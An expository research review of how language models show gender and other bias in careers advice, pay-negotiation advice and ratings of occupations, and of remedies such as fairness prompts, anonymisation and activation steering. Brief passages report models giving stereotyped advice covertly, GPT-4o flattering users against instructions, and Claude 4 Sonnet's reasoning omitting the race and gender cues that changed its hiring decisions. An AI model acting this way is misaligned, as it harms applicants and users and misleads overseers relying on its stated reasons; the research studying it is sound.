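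Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts conversations instead of people. Users asked for personal guidance in 6 per cent of about 639,000 conversations with its chatbot in March and April 2026, and 26 per cent of those, or roughly 10,000 conversations, were about work and careers. Anthropic points out that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead. The alternative matters because a slightly biased chatbot could reduce stereotyping if the user would otherwise have asked a more biased relative.

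### What models advise girls and boys

An auditor can isolate the effect of a user's identity by changing only that identity, as in a matched-CV test. The children's charity Plan International compared the advice that ChatGPT 5.3 gave to girls and boys, using a private browser window so that earlier conversations could not affect the answers. According to Demokraatti's *Selvitys* (2026), a Finnish news report, ChatGPT suggested careers such as nursing and childcare to users who identified as girls, and careers such as medicine and firefighting to boys. It also encouraged boys to ask for higher pay than it did girls.

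The news report gives neither the prompts nor the number of tests. Its examples are evidence that ChatGPT sometimes gives stereotyped advice, but not of how often it does. Plan also surveyed about a hundred young people on four continents about how they use AI, but that figure is not the sample size of the ChatGPT test.

More detailed audits have had similar results. *AI’s Advice to Women?* (Jagielnicka, 2026) describes a 2025 study in the *Journal of Computational Social Science* that gave ChatGPT, Llama and Gemini otherwise identical profiles of women and men. The models recommended technical and engineering jobs more often to men, and social and artistic ones more often to women. They recommended software development only to men and event planning only to women, though such a complete split can occur when there are few recommendations.

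Jagielnicka also reports a study by LLYC, a communications consultancy, that analysed 9,600 recommendations by five models to people aged 16 to 25. The models were three times as likely to steer girls and young women towards social sciences and healthcare. The study is a weaker source than an academic audit, and the figure needs an independent check.

*Where Should I Study?* (2025) found that models recommending university courses steered men towards engineering, and women and transgender users towards social policy. Even when the prompt emphasised a strong background in engineering, women and transgender users received many suggestions to study social policy. In hiring, by contrast, a detailed application can leave little room for stereotypes.

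*Where Should I Study?* also found that geography distorted the advice. Most of these audits vary only gender, though, and there is much less evidence on class and ethnicity. A researcher could test for class bias by changing only a parent's job, say from surgeon to cleaner, and keeping the user's grades and interests the same. If the model then suggested less prestigious careers to the cleaner's child, its ranking of occupations would be affecting its advice.

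Testing in a private browser window keeps earlier conversations from affecting the comparison, but many people have used the same chatbot for months. One 16- or 17-year-old in the UCAS survey had asked AI, "Based on everything you know about me, where should I apply for university?" A chatbot with that much history may have inferred the user's gender and class, or it may have so much information about the user's interests that gender hardly affects the answer. Auditors could test this using accounts with realistic histories that differ only in the user's identity.

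### Advice on pay and conditions

In the most thorough audit, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) sent models 86,000 queries about negotiating a job offer, with the same qualifications, occupations and circumstances for women and men. In the 6,000 queries where users stated their gender and asked an open question, the models recommended salaries that were on average $2,408 higher for men.

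In the other 80,000 queries, only a first name and matching pronouns indicated gender. All four models still recommended higher salaries for men. The average gap was $5,820, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended $15,915 more for men and Llama 3.3 70B only $1,594 more. Each model answered 20,000 queries, so without Claude the average would be about $2,500.

The models also listed different priorities for women and men. In answers to the open question, standard terms such as health and retirement benefits came up about equally often for both. But 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support and 69 per cent of those of parental leave were for women, while 61 per cent of the mentions of stock options and 89 per cent of those of client engagement were for men.

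For the queries with names, Born and colleagues had the models rank 25 terms by importance. The table shows the largest differences. An odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the term higher for women, and a ratio below 1 means they tended to rank it higher for men.

| Employment term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
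| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options | 0.61 |

An odds ratio of 2.32 means that if remote work were in the top half of men's lists 50 per cent of the time, it would be in the top half of women's lists about 70 per cent of the time.

Ranking can create some of these differences by itself. If a model moves remote work and parental leave up a woman's list, everything else has to move down, so salary increases would rank lower for women even if the model didn't associate pay with men. The open-ended question doesn't have this problem, and stock options still came up more often for men.

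To test whether the differences follow a stereotype, Born and colleagues asked 500 American adults how strongly they associate each term with a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more people associated a term with caregivers, the lower the models ranked it for men compared with women (correlation −0.71).

Women may value flexible work more than men on average, but the prompts contained nothing about children or preferences. Born and colleagues argue that when a model lacks this information about a person, applying a group's average to them is discrimination, even if the average is right. They also cite evidence that women's and men's preferences for family-friendly terms differ less once people see what those terms cost them in long-term pay.

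The salary advice is harder to defend in this way. Employers may in fact pay women less, but someone negotiating wants a target, and a lower target could help make the prediction come true.

Born and colleagues did not test whether anyone follows this advice. They point to decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect the result, which makes an effect plausible. Any effect would probably be on pay and working conditions, since these users have already chosen their occupation.

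### Does advice change the careers people suggest?

Someone may follow a chatbot's suggestion to read about nursing, say afterwards that they want to be a nurse, and still become an accountant. Researchers therefore need to measure separately whether people follow advice, whether it changes their stated preferences, and whether it changes the occupation they enter.

Anthropic cites a study by the UK AI Security Institute which found that people are very likely to follow advice from AI, whether the stakes are low or high. But a person who follows advice to accept a job might have accepted it anyway.

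*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of biased advice in an experiment with 123 university students. Each participant read a short biography of a fictional student and wrote a career plan for them. The researchers randomly chose whether the biography used a man's or a woman's name and pronouns. They also randomly assigned participants to write alone, with a neutral version of Llama 3.3, or with a version they had instructed to suggest stereotyped jobs without admitting it.

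Hossain and colleagues counted a suggestion as stereotyped if more than 60 per cent of American workers in the job were of the same sex as the person in the biography. They also used software to find the share of sentences in each plan that described the person as independent or achieving, and calculated

language gap = average share in plans for men − average share in plans for women

The table also includes the results when Llama wrote the plans by itself.

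| | No AI | Neutral AI | Biased AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped jobs, students' plans | 45% | 39% | 71% |
| Stereotyped jobs, Llama's own plans | – | 35% | 74% |
| Language gap, students' plans | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Language gap, Llama's own plans | – | 0.02 | 0.34 |

Students who used the biased model suggested stereotyped jobs almost as often as the model did on its own. They toned down its language more than its choice of jobs. The gap in language between plans for women and plans for men widened mainly because plans for women mentioned independence and achievement less often, while plans for men hardly changed.

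None of the students reported noticing anything unusual. Students who used the biased model rated its influence on their recommendations at 3.5 out of 5, slightly lower than the 3.7 from those who used the neutral model. They knew they had taken advice but not that it was biased, so surveys that ask people how much AI influences them can't measure how far it spreads stereotypes.

Students with the neutral model hardly distinguished between women and men, suggesting male-dominated jobs for 62 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women. Their score of 39 per cent is consistent with this, since someone who suggested engineering for everyone would score about 50 per cent while treating women and men identically. Students without AI scored 45 per cent, but the difference could easily be due to chance, so it does not show that neutral AI reduces stereotyping.

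This experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can pass on a stereotype, but the researchers made the bias much stronger than users would normally encounter. They also told the neutral model to base its suggestions only on the person's experience and skills. A chatbot with neither instruction might have an effect somewhere between the two. The students were also planning someone else's career, and nothing depended on the result. People know far more about themselves than a short biography contains, and have more reason to question advice about their own lives.

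### Trials with people's own careers

Some trials have involved people's own plans, but none has compared biased with unbiased advice. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027) analyse a trial by Soh and others in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers. Some talked with GPT-4o, while others answered nearly identical questions in an online form. The trial ran first with 165 students and then with a larger American sample, of whom 224 finished.

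In the larger sample, those who had talked to GPT-4o ended up less committed to their career plans than those who had written alone (a standardised effect of −0.07) and more doubtful about them (0.04). They were also more flexible about their careers (0.06) and, a month later, had explored a wider range of options (0.13). All these effects are small. Doubting the plan may benefit someone heading for an unsuitable job, but the programme was meant to help people settle on a plan.

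Nepal and colleagues looked for the cause in the trial's 17,930 conversational turns. GPT-4o had been instructed not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. The praise had no detectable link to the outcomes, but pressing people for a decision did. The form asked for each decision once, whereas GPT-4o asked again when people hesitated, and the people it asked most often were left with the most doubt.

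Nepal and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, but the doubt could also have caused the questions. Someone already unsure would hesitate more and so receive more requests to decide. A trial that randomly limited the number of the model's requests would show which came first.

A trial of AI career coaching found a benefit over no support, but not over a questionnaire. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) asked 517 employed adults to set three career goals for the coming month. They randomly assigned people to do this with an AI coach based on Claude, after a written questionnaire on similar topics, or with no support. Two weeks later, the 323 people in the final analysis rated their progress on a scale from 1 to 7, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no support.

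The coach's advantage over no support is (3.45 − 3.02) / 1.29, or 0.33 standard deviations, which is statistically significant. Its advantage over the questionnaire is 0.08 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. With about 110 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the comparison with the questionnaire runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.35, so the coach could still have a useful advantage that the trial didn't detect.

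Schimpf and colleagues argue that the coach helps by making people feel accountable. People who talked to it felt more accountable for their goals, and those who felt more accountable reported more progress. But the researchers did not randomly assign that feeling, so it may partly reflect how motivated people already were. People who feel accountable to a coach may also exaggerate their progress.

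In both trials, people seem able to get most of the benefit of talking to a chatbot from a list of good questions. Neither trial tested whether a model's job recommendations changed which occupations people chose, which is how a stereotype would affect them.

### Trials without results yet

A trial in Kenya should provide the first good evidence on how AI career advice affects jobs and earnings. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya* (2026), its registry entry, describes an experiment with about 4,000 young jobseekers. A quarter get advice from an AI tool called Compass, a quarter from a human mentor, a quarter from both and a quarter from neither. Compass asks about a person's skills and preferences and recommends jobs and career paths. Half of those who use it also discuss with the AI how to act on its recommendations, which the conversation doesn't change. Comparing the two halves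 will show how much encouragement adds to the effect of the recommendations alone.

The researcher will measure whether people apply for jobs in the recommended field, whether they find paid work, how much they earn, and how well their main job fits the preferences they stated at the start. The trial can therefore distinguish following the advice from getting a job. Random assignment was complete by 31 August 2026, and the advice was due to end on 18 September. The researcher will measure the main outcomes six to nine months later, so we can't expect results before spring 2027.

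The registered outcomes don't include stereotyping, but the data could provide a test. Because the researcher assigned people at random, the effect of Compass on women would be

share of women in female-dominated jobs with Compass − share without it

A positive result would mean that Compass moves women towards jobs that women already do. The same calculation would work for men. A comparison among women who found work would be less reliable if Compass also affected which women found work.

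Two smaller experiments at the Harbin Institute of Technology in Shenzhen have not posted any results either. In *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Individual Career Preferences*, Wang (2026) had 93 students play a jobseeker and rate six jobs, three that matched the jobseeker's skills and three that matched the jobseeker's hobbies. Some students saw advice, written in advance by the chatbot DeepSeek, that pointed out where the hobby jobs were a poor match. The experiment finished in March 2026. If the students who saw this advice prefer the jobs that match the jobseeker's skills, it will show that they follow advice in a role-play, but not that their own preferences have changed.

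Wang (2026) registered the other experiment as *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on the Quality...* and plans to recruit 180 to 240 people. It was still in development when the registry entry was last updated in January 2026. Participants will rank job offers with or without AI, and the study will measure the quality of a decision by how closely the ranking matches an algorithm's. People who use AI might score higher only because the AI and the algorithm judge CVs in similar ways.

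### From individual choices to the labour market

Even advice that changes people's preferences may have little effect on who enters an occupation. A rough estimate is

change in entrants = share who get the advice × change in their preferences × share who act on the change

Suppose a fifth of students ask a chatbot for careers advice, as in the Prospects survey. Suppose also that its answers raise the share of them who want to be nurses by five percentage points, and that half of those who change their minds become nurses (both figures are invented). The share of all students who become nurses would then rise by 0.2 × 5 × 0.5, or half a percentage point. That would be a large effect for nursing schools, but hard to detect among everything else that affects career choice.

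Computer science shows how strong those other influences can be. When asked what to study, chatbots almost always include AI in their suggestions, yet undergraduate computing enrolment in the United States fell by more than 12 per cent in autumn 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. We therefore can't infer what students will choose from what models recommend. Chatbots may still have influenced students, since enrolment might have fallen further without them.

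Fear about how AI will affect jobs probably influences career choice. Prospects' *AI early career fears rise* (2026) reports that 13 per cent of students and people early in their careers had already changed their plans because of AI, up from 10 per cent a year earlier. Education Week (2026) reports that 43 per cent of students in an American survey said AI would influence which career they pursue. These figures concern how people expect AI to change work. A study that only compared career choices before and after ChatGPT's release could not separate the effect of those expectations from the effect of chatbots' advice.

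None of this research tests whether a model's errors about an occupation's standing affect who enters it. An experiment could randomly assign school-leavers to one of two chatbots that differ only in how they portray a few occupations. For example, GPT-4 underrated the social value of firefighters, so one chatbot could describe that value as GPT-4 rated it and the other as the public rated it. Researchers would ask the school-leavers straight afterwards how interested they were in each job, and check a year or two later what they had applied for.

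Measuring applications would take longer and require far more people than measuring stated interest. If 10 per cent of people would normally apply for one of these jobs, detecting a rise to 12 per cent would require about 3,800 people in each group. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in stated interest would require only about 400 in each group.

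## Testing whether it affects public views of work

People who never ask a chatbot about careers still come across chatbot-written descriptions of jobs in articles, adverts and homework. If these descriptions changed how the public regards an occupation, they could affect far more people than hiring software or careers advice does. The effect on each person would probably be small, though, and small changes in opinion are hard to trace to their cause.

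### What would count as evidence

Repeating the British survey would not be enough, because chatbot trainers might score higher now just because ChatGPT has made the job familiar. An experiment can rule out such explanations by measuring people's beliefs about a job, showing a random half of them a model's output about it, and measuring again:

effect = change in the exposed group − change in the control group

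Subtracting the control group's change removes any change that would have happened anyway, such as people answering differently the second time because they have thought about the question. The control group should also see something, so that both groups spend similar time and effort. *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), a study of replies to stereotypes about women, used neutral exchanges written by ChatGPT for this purpose, on topics such as travel and pets.

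Researchers also need to ask participants again days or weeks later, because someone who has just seen pictures of ten male engineers may answer from memory of the pictures without having changed their mind. *Just the Facts* (2026), which examines conversations with chatbots about conspiracy beliefs, includes data from such a follow-up about 12 days later. No experiment on occupations appears to combine ratings beforehand, a control group and a later follow-up.

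### Pictures of workers

The earliest evidence comes from image searches. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay in which search results shifted people's beliefs about the mix of men and women in an occupation by about 7 per cent.

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) used four jobs that few Americans know: chandler, draper, lapidary and peruker (a wig-maker). Their 130 participants first said whether a man or a woman was more likely to do each job, and tended to say a man. They then saw image results with nine men to every woman for some of the jobs, and equal numbers for the others. Afterwards, they thought a woman more likely 31 per cent of the time for jobs with mostly male images and 58 per cent of the time for jobs with balanced ones. When choosing between a male and a female applicant, they also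 picked the woman more often for jobs with balanced images.

Most of this difference came from the balanced pictures. The male-dominated ones barely changed people's answers, so this experiment is better evidence that balanced results weaken a stereotype than that skewed ones strengthen it. In a second experiment, with 137 people, results with nine men to every woman did make participants more likely to picture a man.

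Testing unfamiliar jobs makes the effect of the pictures easy to isolate but probably exaggerates it. Someone who has never heard of a peruker has no other information, so guessing from the pictures is sensible. But most people already have an idea of who becomes a nurse or an engineer.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2025) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce headshots of financial managers. White men appeared in 85 per cent of the headshots, but men of all races make up only 44 per cent of financial managers in the United States.

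In an experiment, 100 people saw six faces at a time, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They each did this 100 times. They then looked at the AI pictures, three at a time for a second and a half, and repeated the task. A control group looked at abstract patterns instead.

| Percentage of choices that were white men | Before | After | Change |
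|---|---|---|---|
| Saw AI pictures of financial managers | 32.4 | 38.2 | +5.8 |
| Saw abstract patterns | 28.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |

The effect is about seven percentage points (5.8 − (−1.1)). Glickman and Sharot found it again in a follow-up experiment with a slightly different task, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But they told participants that AI had made the pictures and then repeated the question, so some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers expected. A comparison group that saw abstract patterns doesn't control for this. A better one would have seen AI pictures of financial managers in realistic demographic proportions. Glickman and Sharot also did not retest participants later, and they write that nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

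### From pictures to text

A picture of a worker almost always shows their sex and rough age, whereas a chatbot can describe financial managers for several paragraphs without mentioning either. Text can also state that a job is indispensable or needs little skill, which a headshot can hardly convey. The picture experiments therefore provide some evidence about beliefs on who does a job, but none about its prestige or social value.

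People may also give a chatbot's text extra weight because they know it comes from AI. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw a partner's answer and could change their own. The table shows how often they changed their answer when the partner disagreed.

| | Told the partner was AI | Told the partner was human |
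|---|---|---|
| Answers came from AI | 33% | 17% |
| Answers came from a person | 32% | 11% |

The label mattered more than the source of the answers. However, participants saw the twelve faces for only half a second, so they had good reason to doubt themselves. They may be less willing to defer to a chatbot about how useful nurses are.

The closest study that uses a chatbot's text and measures social value is *A Day in Their Shoes* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-4o write interactive stories in which the reader spends a day as a janitor, caregiver, firefighter or police officer and decides what to do. They randomly assigned 100 people in China, whose average age was 25, to one of the four jobs. Before and after the story, participants rated the job's contribution to society and how much society would suffer without it. These are the average ratings on a scale from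 1 to 7.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Janitors | 2.36 | 3.86 |
| Caregivers | 2.80 | 3.76 |
| Firefighters | 4.20 | 4.78 |
| Police officers | 5.00 | 5.24 |

Only the increases for janitors and caregivers were statistically significant. With 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real increase for firefighters. It had no comparison group that read something else, so some of the change may come from answering the questions twice or from guessing the purpose of the study. If the 0.24-point rise in the police group came from repetition alone, and repetition had the same effect on ratings of janitors, the story would still account for most of their 1.5-point rise. This comparison is rough because police officers started with much higher ratings.

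Yuan and colleagues designed the stories to create sympathy, so a routine answer about cleaning jobs would probably have less effect. People may also come to respect a job more without wanting to do it. One participant said the story might increase empathy for firefighters while making people more reluctant to become firefighters themselves.

Subtler exposure may have no effect. In *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), people wrote with the help of predictive text and then answered questions about how competent or liberal various social groups are. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who had written without suggestions, though the control group was small. The questions were also about social groups such as straight men, not occupations. No experiment appears to have measured how people rate a job's prestige before and after reading a chatbot's ordinary answers about it.

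### When a model's ratings become data

A model can influence views of work even among people who never read its answers. Researchers publish models' ratings of occupations, and officials and journalists then treat the ratings as facts about those occupations. Scores for how exposed each job is to AI have already spread this way, and the prestige scales that de Vries and colleagues made by prompting models could too.

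The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs*, a 2023 paper by Eloundou and colleagues. Human raters and a language model judged whether a tool built on such a model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. A job's exposure is the share of its tasks that meet this test. The paper found that 80 per cent of American workers had jobs in which at least a tenth of the tasks were exposed.

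*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) traced how later research used these figures and found that it often left out the original paper's caveats. The scores describe the abilities of an early 2023 model and rely on American job descriptions, yet researchers have applied them to Denmark and Britain. A high score means that AI could speed up much of the work, but a worker who reads that their occupation is "highly exposed" may well wrongly conclude that the job will disappear.

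The scores also depend on which model does the rating. Yin and colleagues found that average exposure ranged from 14 to 51 per cent across three newer models, a 3.6-fold spread. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them much lower. One model classed 3 per cent of occupations as high risk, while another classed 51 per cent that way.

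These results have already been reported inaccurately. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), an opinion piece by Yin, who also wrote the study, describes the range of 14 to 51 per cent as the share of occupations with high exposure, whereas the paper gives it as the average exposure. The piece also says that one model's scores predict gains in employment, but the paper's abstract reports a positive estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Newspaper reports will probably lose more of these details.

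### Does the ordering hold up better than the level?

Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, had nine models estimate how far AI could speed up 44 kinds of task in 25 groups of British occupations. They weighted the estimates by how important workers said each task was in their own job. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 per cent to 38 per cent, depending on the model. But the models ranked jobs similarly, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, so the ordering was much more reliable than the scores themselves, as with GPT-4's prestige ratings.

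Averaging several models makes the ordering more reliable still. If a single model's ratings have reliability *r* (the share of their variation that reflects what the models agree on), the standard formula for the average of *k* models is

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* at 0.75 and nine models, this gives 0.96, the figure Henseke and colleagues report. Averaging can't correct an error that all nine models share.

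The ordering is not always stable either. Yin told Northwestern University that the rankings in her study barely correlate. Lund and colleagues add that the models in that study disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. By contrast, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored jobs by how feasible it would be to train AI on their tasks through trial and error, and found correlations of about 0.97 between its main model and two others. The average scores were also close, between 29 and 33. Agreement therefore seems to depend heavily on what researchers ask and how precisely they define it, though nobody appears to have given one set of models all three sets of instructions.

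The effect of the choice of model also depends on how researchers use the scores. Henseke and colleagues found that pay in more exposed British jobs had fallen by about 2 per cent relative to pay in less exposed ones, whichever model rated the jobs. The fall began before ChatGPT was released, so AI may not be the cause. For job adverts, the direction of the result depended on the model. After the researchers allowed for how easily people can do each job from home, seven models' scores implied that advertising had risen in more exposed jobs since 2022, and two implied a small fall.

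Scores based on records of what people do with chatbots don't rely on a model's answers, but they have a similar weakness. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching from one platform's records to another's changed an estimated effect on employment by a factor of 1.9. A platform's users are not a representative sample of workers, so its records partly reflect who its customers are.

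Public bodies face the same problem. Henseke and colleagues report that Skills England, a British government agency, got significantly different scores when it reran the same prompts for its new classification of skills, and then changed its procedure. Researchers also continue to publish new indices. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, ranked 774 American occupations using scores from a single model, averaging 20 ratings for each pair of a robot capability and a human ability. As with GPT-4's 50 runs, averaging reduces random variation but not the model's bias. Sartor and colleagues did check the scores against a survey of people, and they stress that the index is an upper bound on what robots might affect. But a journalist could easily turn the ranking, which puts airline pilots 14th, into a story about robots replacing pilots.

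This evidence shows that unreliable ratings enter public debate, but not that they change how people regard a job. Because the models disagree, researchers could test this by showing some people Claude's high score for accountants and others Gemini's lower one. They could then ask both groups how prestigious accountancy is and whether they would recommend it to a school-leaver. Both scores are real, so the researchers would not have to invent any.

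### How large could the feedback be?

Without direct evidence, we can at least work out what would have to be true for the effect to be large. Relative to each source's average, GPT-4 rated the social value of chatbot trainers 17 points above the public's rating. Suppose that 30 per cent of people see descriptions reflecting GPT-4's rating, and that each of them moves 10 per cent of the way towards it. Both shares are assumptions. Then

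shift in average opinion = 0.3 × 0.1 × 17 = 0.5 points

Repeating the British survey could not detect a shift this small, because its averages for less familiar jobs are uncertain by about a point.

The 10 per cent is a guess, but the experiments suggest it is not absurd. Stable Diffusion's pictures showed white men 85 per cent of the time, and participants had chosen white men 32 per cent of the time before seeing them, so the seven-point effect closed about 13 per cent of the gap. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overestimated by 25 points. Their estimates rose by two points, or 8 per cent of the algorithm's overestimate. In both experiments people saw the biased output many times in one session, so 10 per cent is probably too high for a single chatbot answer.

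Repeated exposure could make the shift larger. If each exposure closes 10 per cent of the remaining gap, *n* exposures will close 1 − 0.9*ⁿ* of the original gap. The table gives the shift in average opinion, in points, with and without forgetting.

| Exposures | Nothing fades | Half the shift fades between exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| No limit | 5.1 | 0.9 |

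If nothing fades, the people who see the descriptions eventually adopt GPT-4's view, and average opinion moves by 0.3 × 17, or 5.1 points. If half the shift fades each time, average opinion never moves by as much as one point. Whether the effect lasts therefore matters more than its size on the first day, and none of the experiments on occupations tested whether it does.

The other way for the effect to grow is through training data. Suppose that a new model's rating is the average view in its training text plus whatever distortion the training itself adds, and that a fifth of the text about chatbot trainers comes from the old model. If we ignore the small change in public opinion,

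new gap = distortion added in training + 0.2 × old gap

If training adds 17 points to each model, the gap grows from 17 to 20.4 in the next model and levels off at about 21. Each model would then move public opinion by about 0.6 points instead of 0.5. If the next model's training adds no distortion, the gap falls to 3.4 points. Under these assumptions, recycled text makes a persistent distortion about a quarter larger but cannot sustain one by itself.

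A model can also exaggerate the human judgements it is trained on. Glickman and Sharot trained a small image-recognition network on the judgements of people who called slightly more than half of the sets of faces sad, and the network called 65 per cent of them sad. People who learned from other people's answers did not exaggerate them in this way. But in the same research, people who worked with an accurate algorithm on the moving dots became more accurate themselves. A chatbot that correctly described who does a job might likewise correct a mistaken belief.

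An experiment on how people rate the job of chatbot trainer could replace the assumed 10 per cent with a measurement. It would have to detect a shift of 1.7 points among those who read the description. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 2,200 people in each group. Having everyone rate the job beforehand would cut that to about 1,100, if their first and second ratings correlate at about 0.7.

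## Reducing the distortion and checking that it has gone

Before correcting how a model represents occupations, a developer has to decide what a correct answer would be, which depends on what the model is being used for. If a school-leaver asks a chatbot whether people look down on lifeguards, the answer should reflect public opinion, and British respondents rated lifeguards' prestige well above the average. If the school-leaver also asks about pay, the answer should match wage statistics.

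Suppose an employer asks a model whom to interview for a job as a safety officer, and one applicant used to be a lifeguard. The model's recommendation should depend only on evidence that the applicant can do the job. It should not depend on the applicant's sex or ethnicity, or on the public's regard for lifeguards, even if the model can estimate that regard accurately.

A remedy for one use can therefore do harm in another. If a developer raised GPT-4's rating of lifeguards to match the survey, the model's careers advice would improve, but a hiring tool built on it might go from unfairly penalising lifeguards to unfairly favouring them. A model trained to ignore sex everywhere might refuse to tell a pupil that most nurses are women. Correcting the careers tool and the hiring tool separately is safer than correcting the model they share, but this doesn't help people who use an ordinary chatbot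 for everything.

### Instructions against bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested this in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using 111 real CVs from IT workers. They changed the names and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and asked models whether to interview each applicant. Every prompt included one of four instructions, ranging from a reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long statement of fairness principles.

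With a simple prompt, the instructions seemed to work. In all four open models, interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by less than about two percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The gap for Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points, in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. The models also favoured women over men, though generally by less.

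This looks like overcorrection, although two of the four instructions explicitly warned against favouring disadvantaged groups, and deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference. All the reported gaps come from prompts with an instruction, so we can't tell whether the instructions caused them. Running the same prompts without any instruction would show whether they did.

Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the prompt limited acceptances to the top 10 per cent of applicants. Reading the reasoning didn't reveal the bias. On 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's identity, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams because her military IT experience was transferable, but counted the same experience against Todd Baker and rejected him.

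Other evidence is mixed. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) cites one study in which fairness instructions reduced bias about disability and another in which they only hid bias. Instructions also can't supply missing knowledge. If a model underrates lifeguards, telling it to be fair doesn't teach it what the public thinks of them. Prompting GPT-4 to answer as an older non-white man barely brought its answers closer to that group's.

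### Supplying current facts

A developer can instead give the model the facts it gets wrong. OpenAI got almost exact average wages from GPT-5.4 by telling it to use an official source. A careers chatbot could likewise look up prestige in the British survey, which covers 576 occupations.

This corrects only what the source contains. Official averages for whole occupations wouldn't stop models from overestimating the pay for AI job titles. Sources also go out of date. The British survey is from March 2022, so it probably misstates how people now regard chatbot trainers. And a chatbot could quote the right salary for nurses and still recommend nursing mainly to girls.

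In hiring, the equivalent is a detailed job description. *Can AI Judge You?* found little or no bias on average when models were given a clear description. Karvonen and Marks mostly left such descriptions out, so the gaps they measured may be larger than those an employer would see after listing the job's tasks and requirements.

### Removing names and other cues

The rest of a CV often reveals an applicant's group even when employers remove the name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, started with 100 neutral CVs for Singapore and made 4,000 versions by adding languages, hobbies, volunteering and other activities that suggested the applicant's gender and one of four ethnic groups. The 18 models they tested could usually infer the group, and favoured applicants whose details suggested they were Chinese or white men. Asking the models for an explanation sometimes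 seemed to make the bias worse.

Karvonen and Marks found a similar problem with universities. They added membership of an alumni network to anonymous CVs, and models favoured applicants linked to Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. Because the bias was against minorities in Singapore but in their favour in the American test, an employer can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores.

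Even the wording of a CV can reveal the applicant's sex. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Qwen wrote German CVs for people with identical qualifications but different names, and the language of all three showed gendered patterns. Removing more cues eventually removes useful information, such as a trainee teacher's experience of coaching children. It also can't stop a model from undervaluing an applicant's previous occupation, because the employer needs to know what that occupation was.

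### Training on balanced examples

Further training could show the model women and men doing each job equally often, but equal numbers in the training data may not produce equal numbers in the answers. The finished OLMo 7B wrote mostly about women, although the example answers it was trained on leaned towards men. Developers would have to adjust the mix until the model's answers met their target.

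Balancing the sexes would not correct errors about prestige either. Developers could address those by training the model on survey ratings of prestige for some occupations and testing it on others. If the model's ratings improved only for the occupations it was trained on, it would have memorised scores instead of learning how the public judges jobs.

Employers can also use a model built for recruitment. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares general models with one such model on accuracy and bias. Such a comparison can help an employer choose a product, but it can't isolate the effect of balanced training, because the models differ in many other ways.

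### Editing the model's internal states

Karvonen and Marks had more success with changing the model's activations. They found a direction for race and another for gender much as Fuentes and Mueller found their expertise vector, by subtracting the average activations for one group from those for another. They then moved the activations to the midpoint between the two groups:

new **h** = **h** − (**h** · **u** − b)**u**

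Here **h** is the activations, **u** is the gender direction, scaled to a length of 1, and b is the midpoint. If prompts about men average 3 along this direction and prompts about women average 1, b is 2. A CV that scores 3.4 with a man's name and 0.9 with a woman's before the change scores 2 with either name afterwards. The researchers made this change in every layer and for every token.

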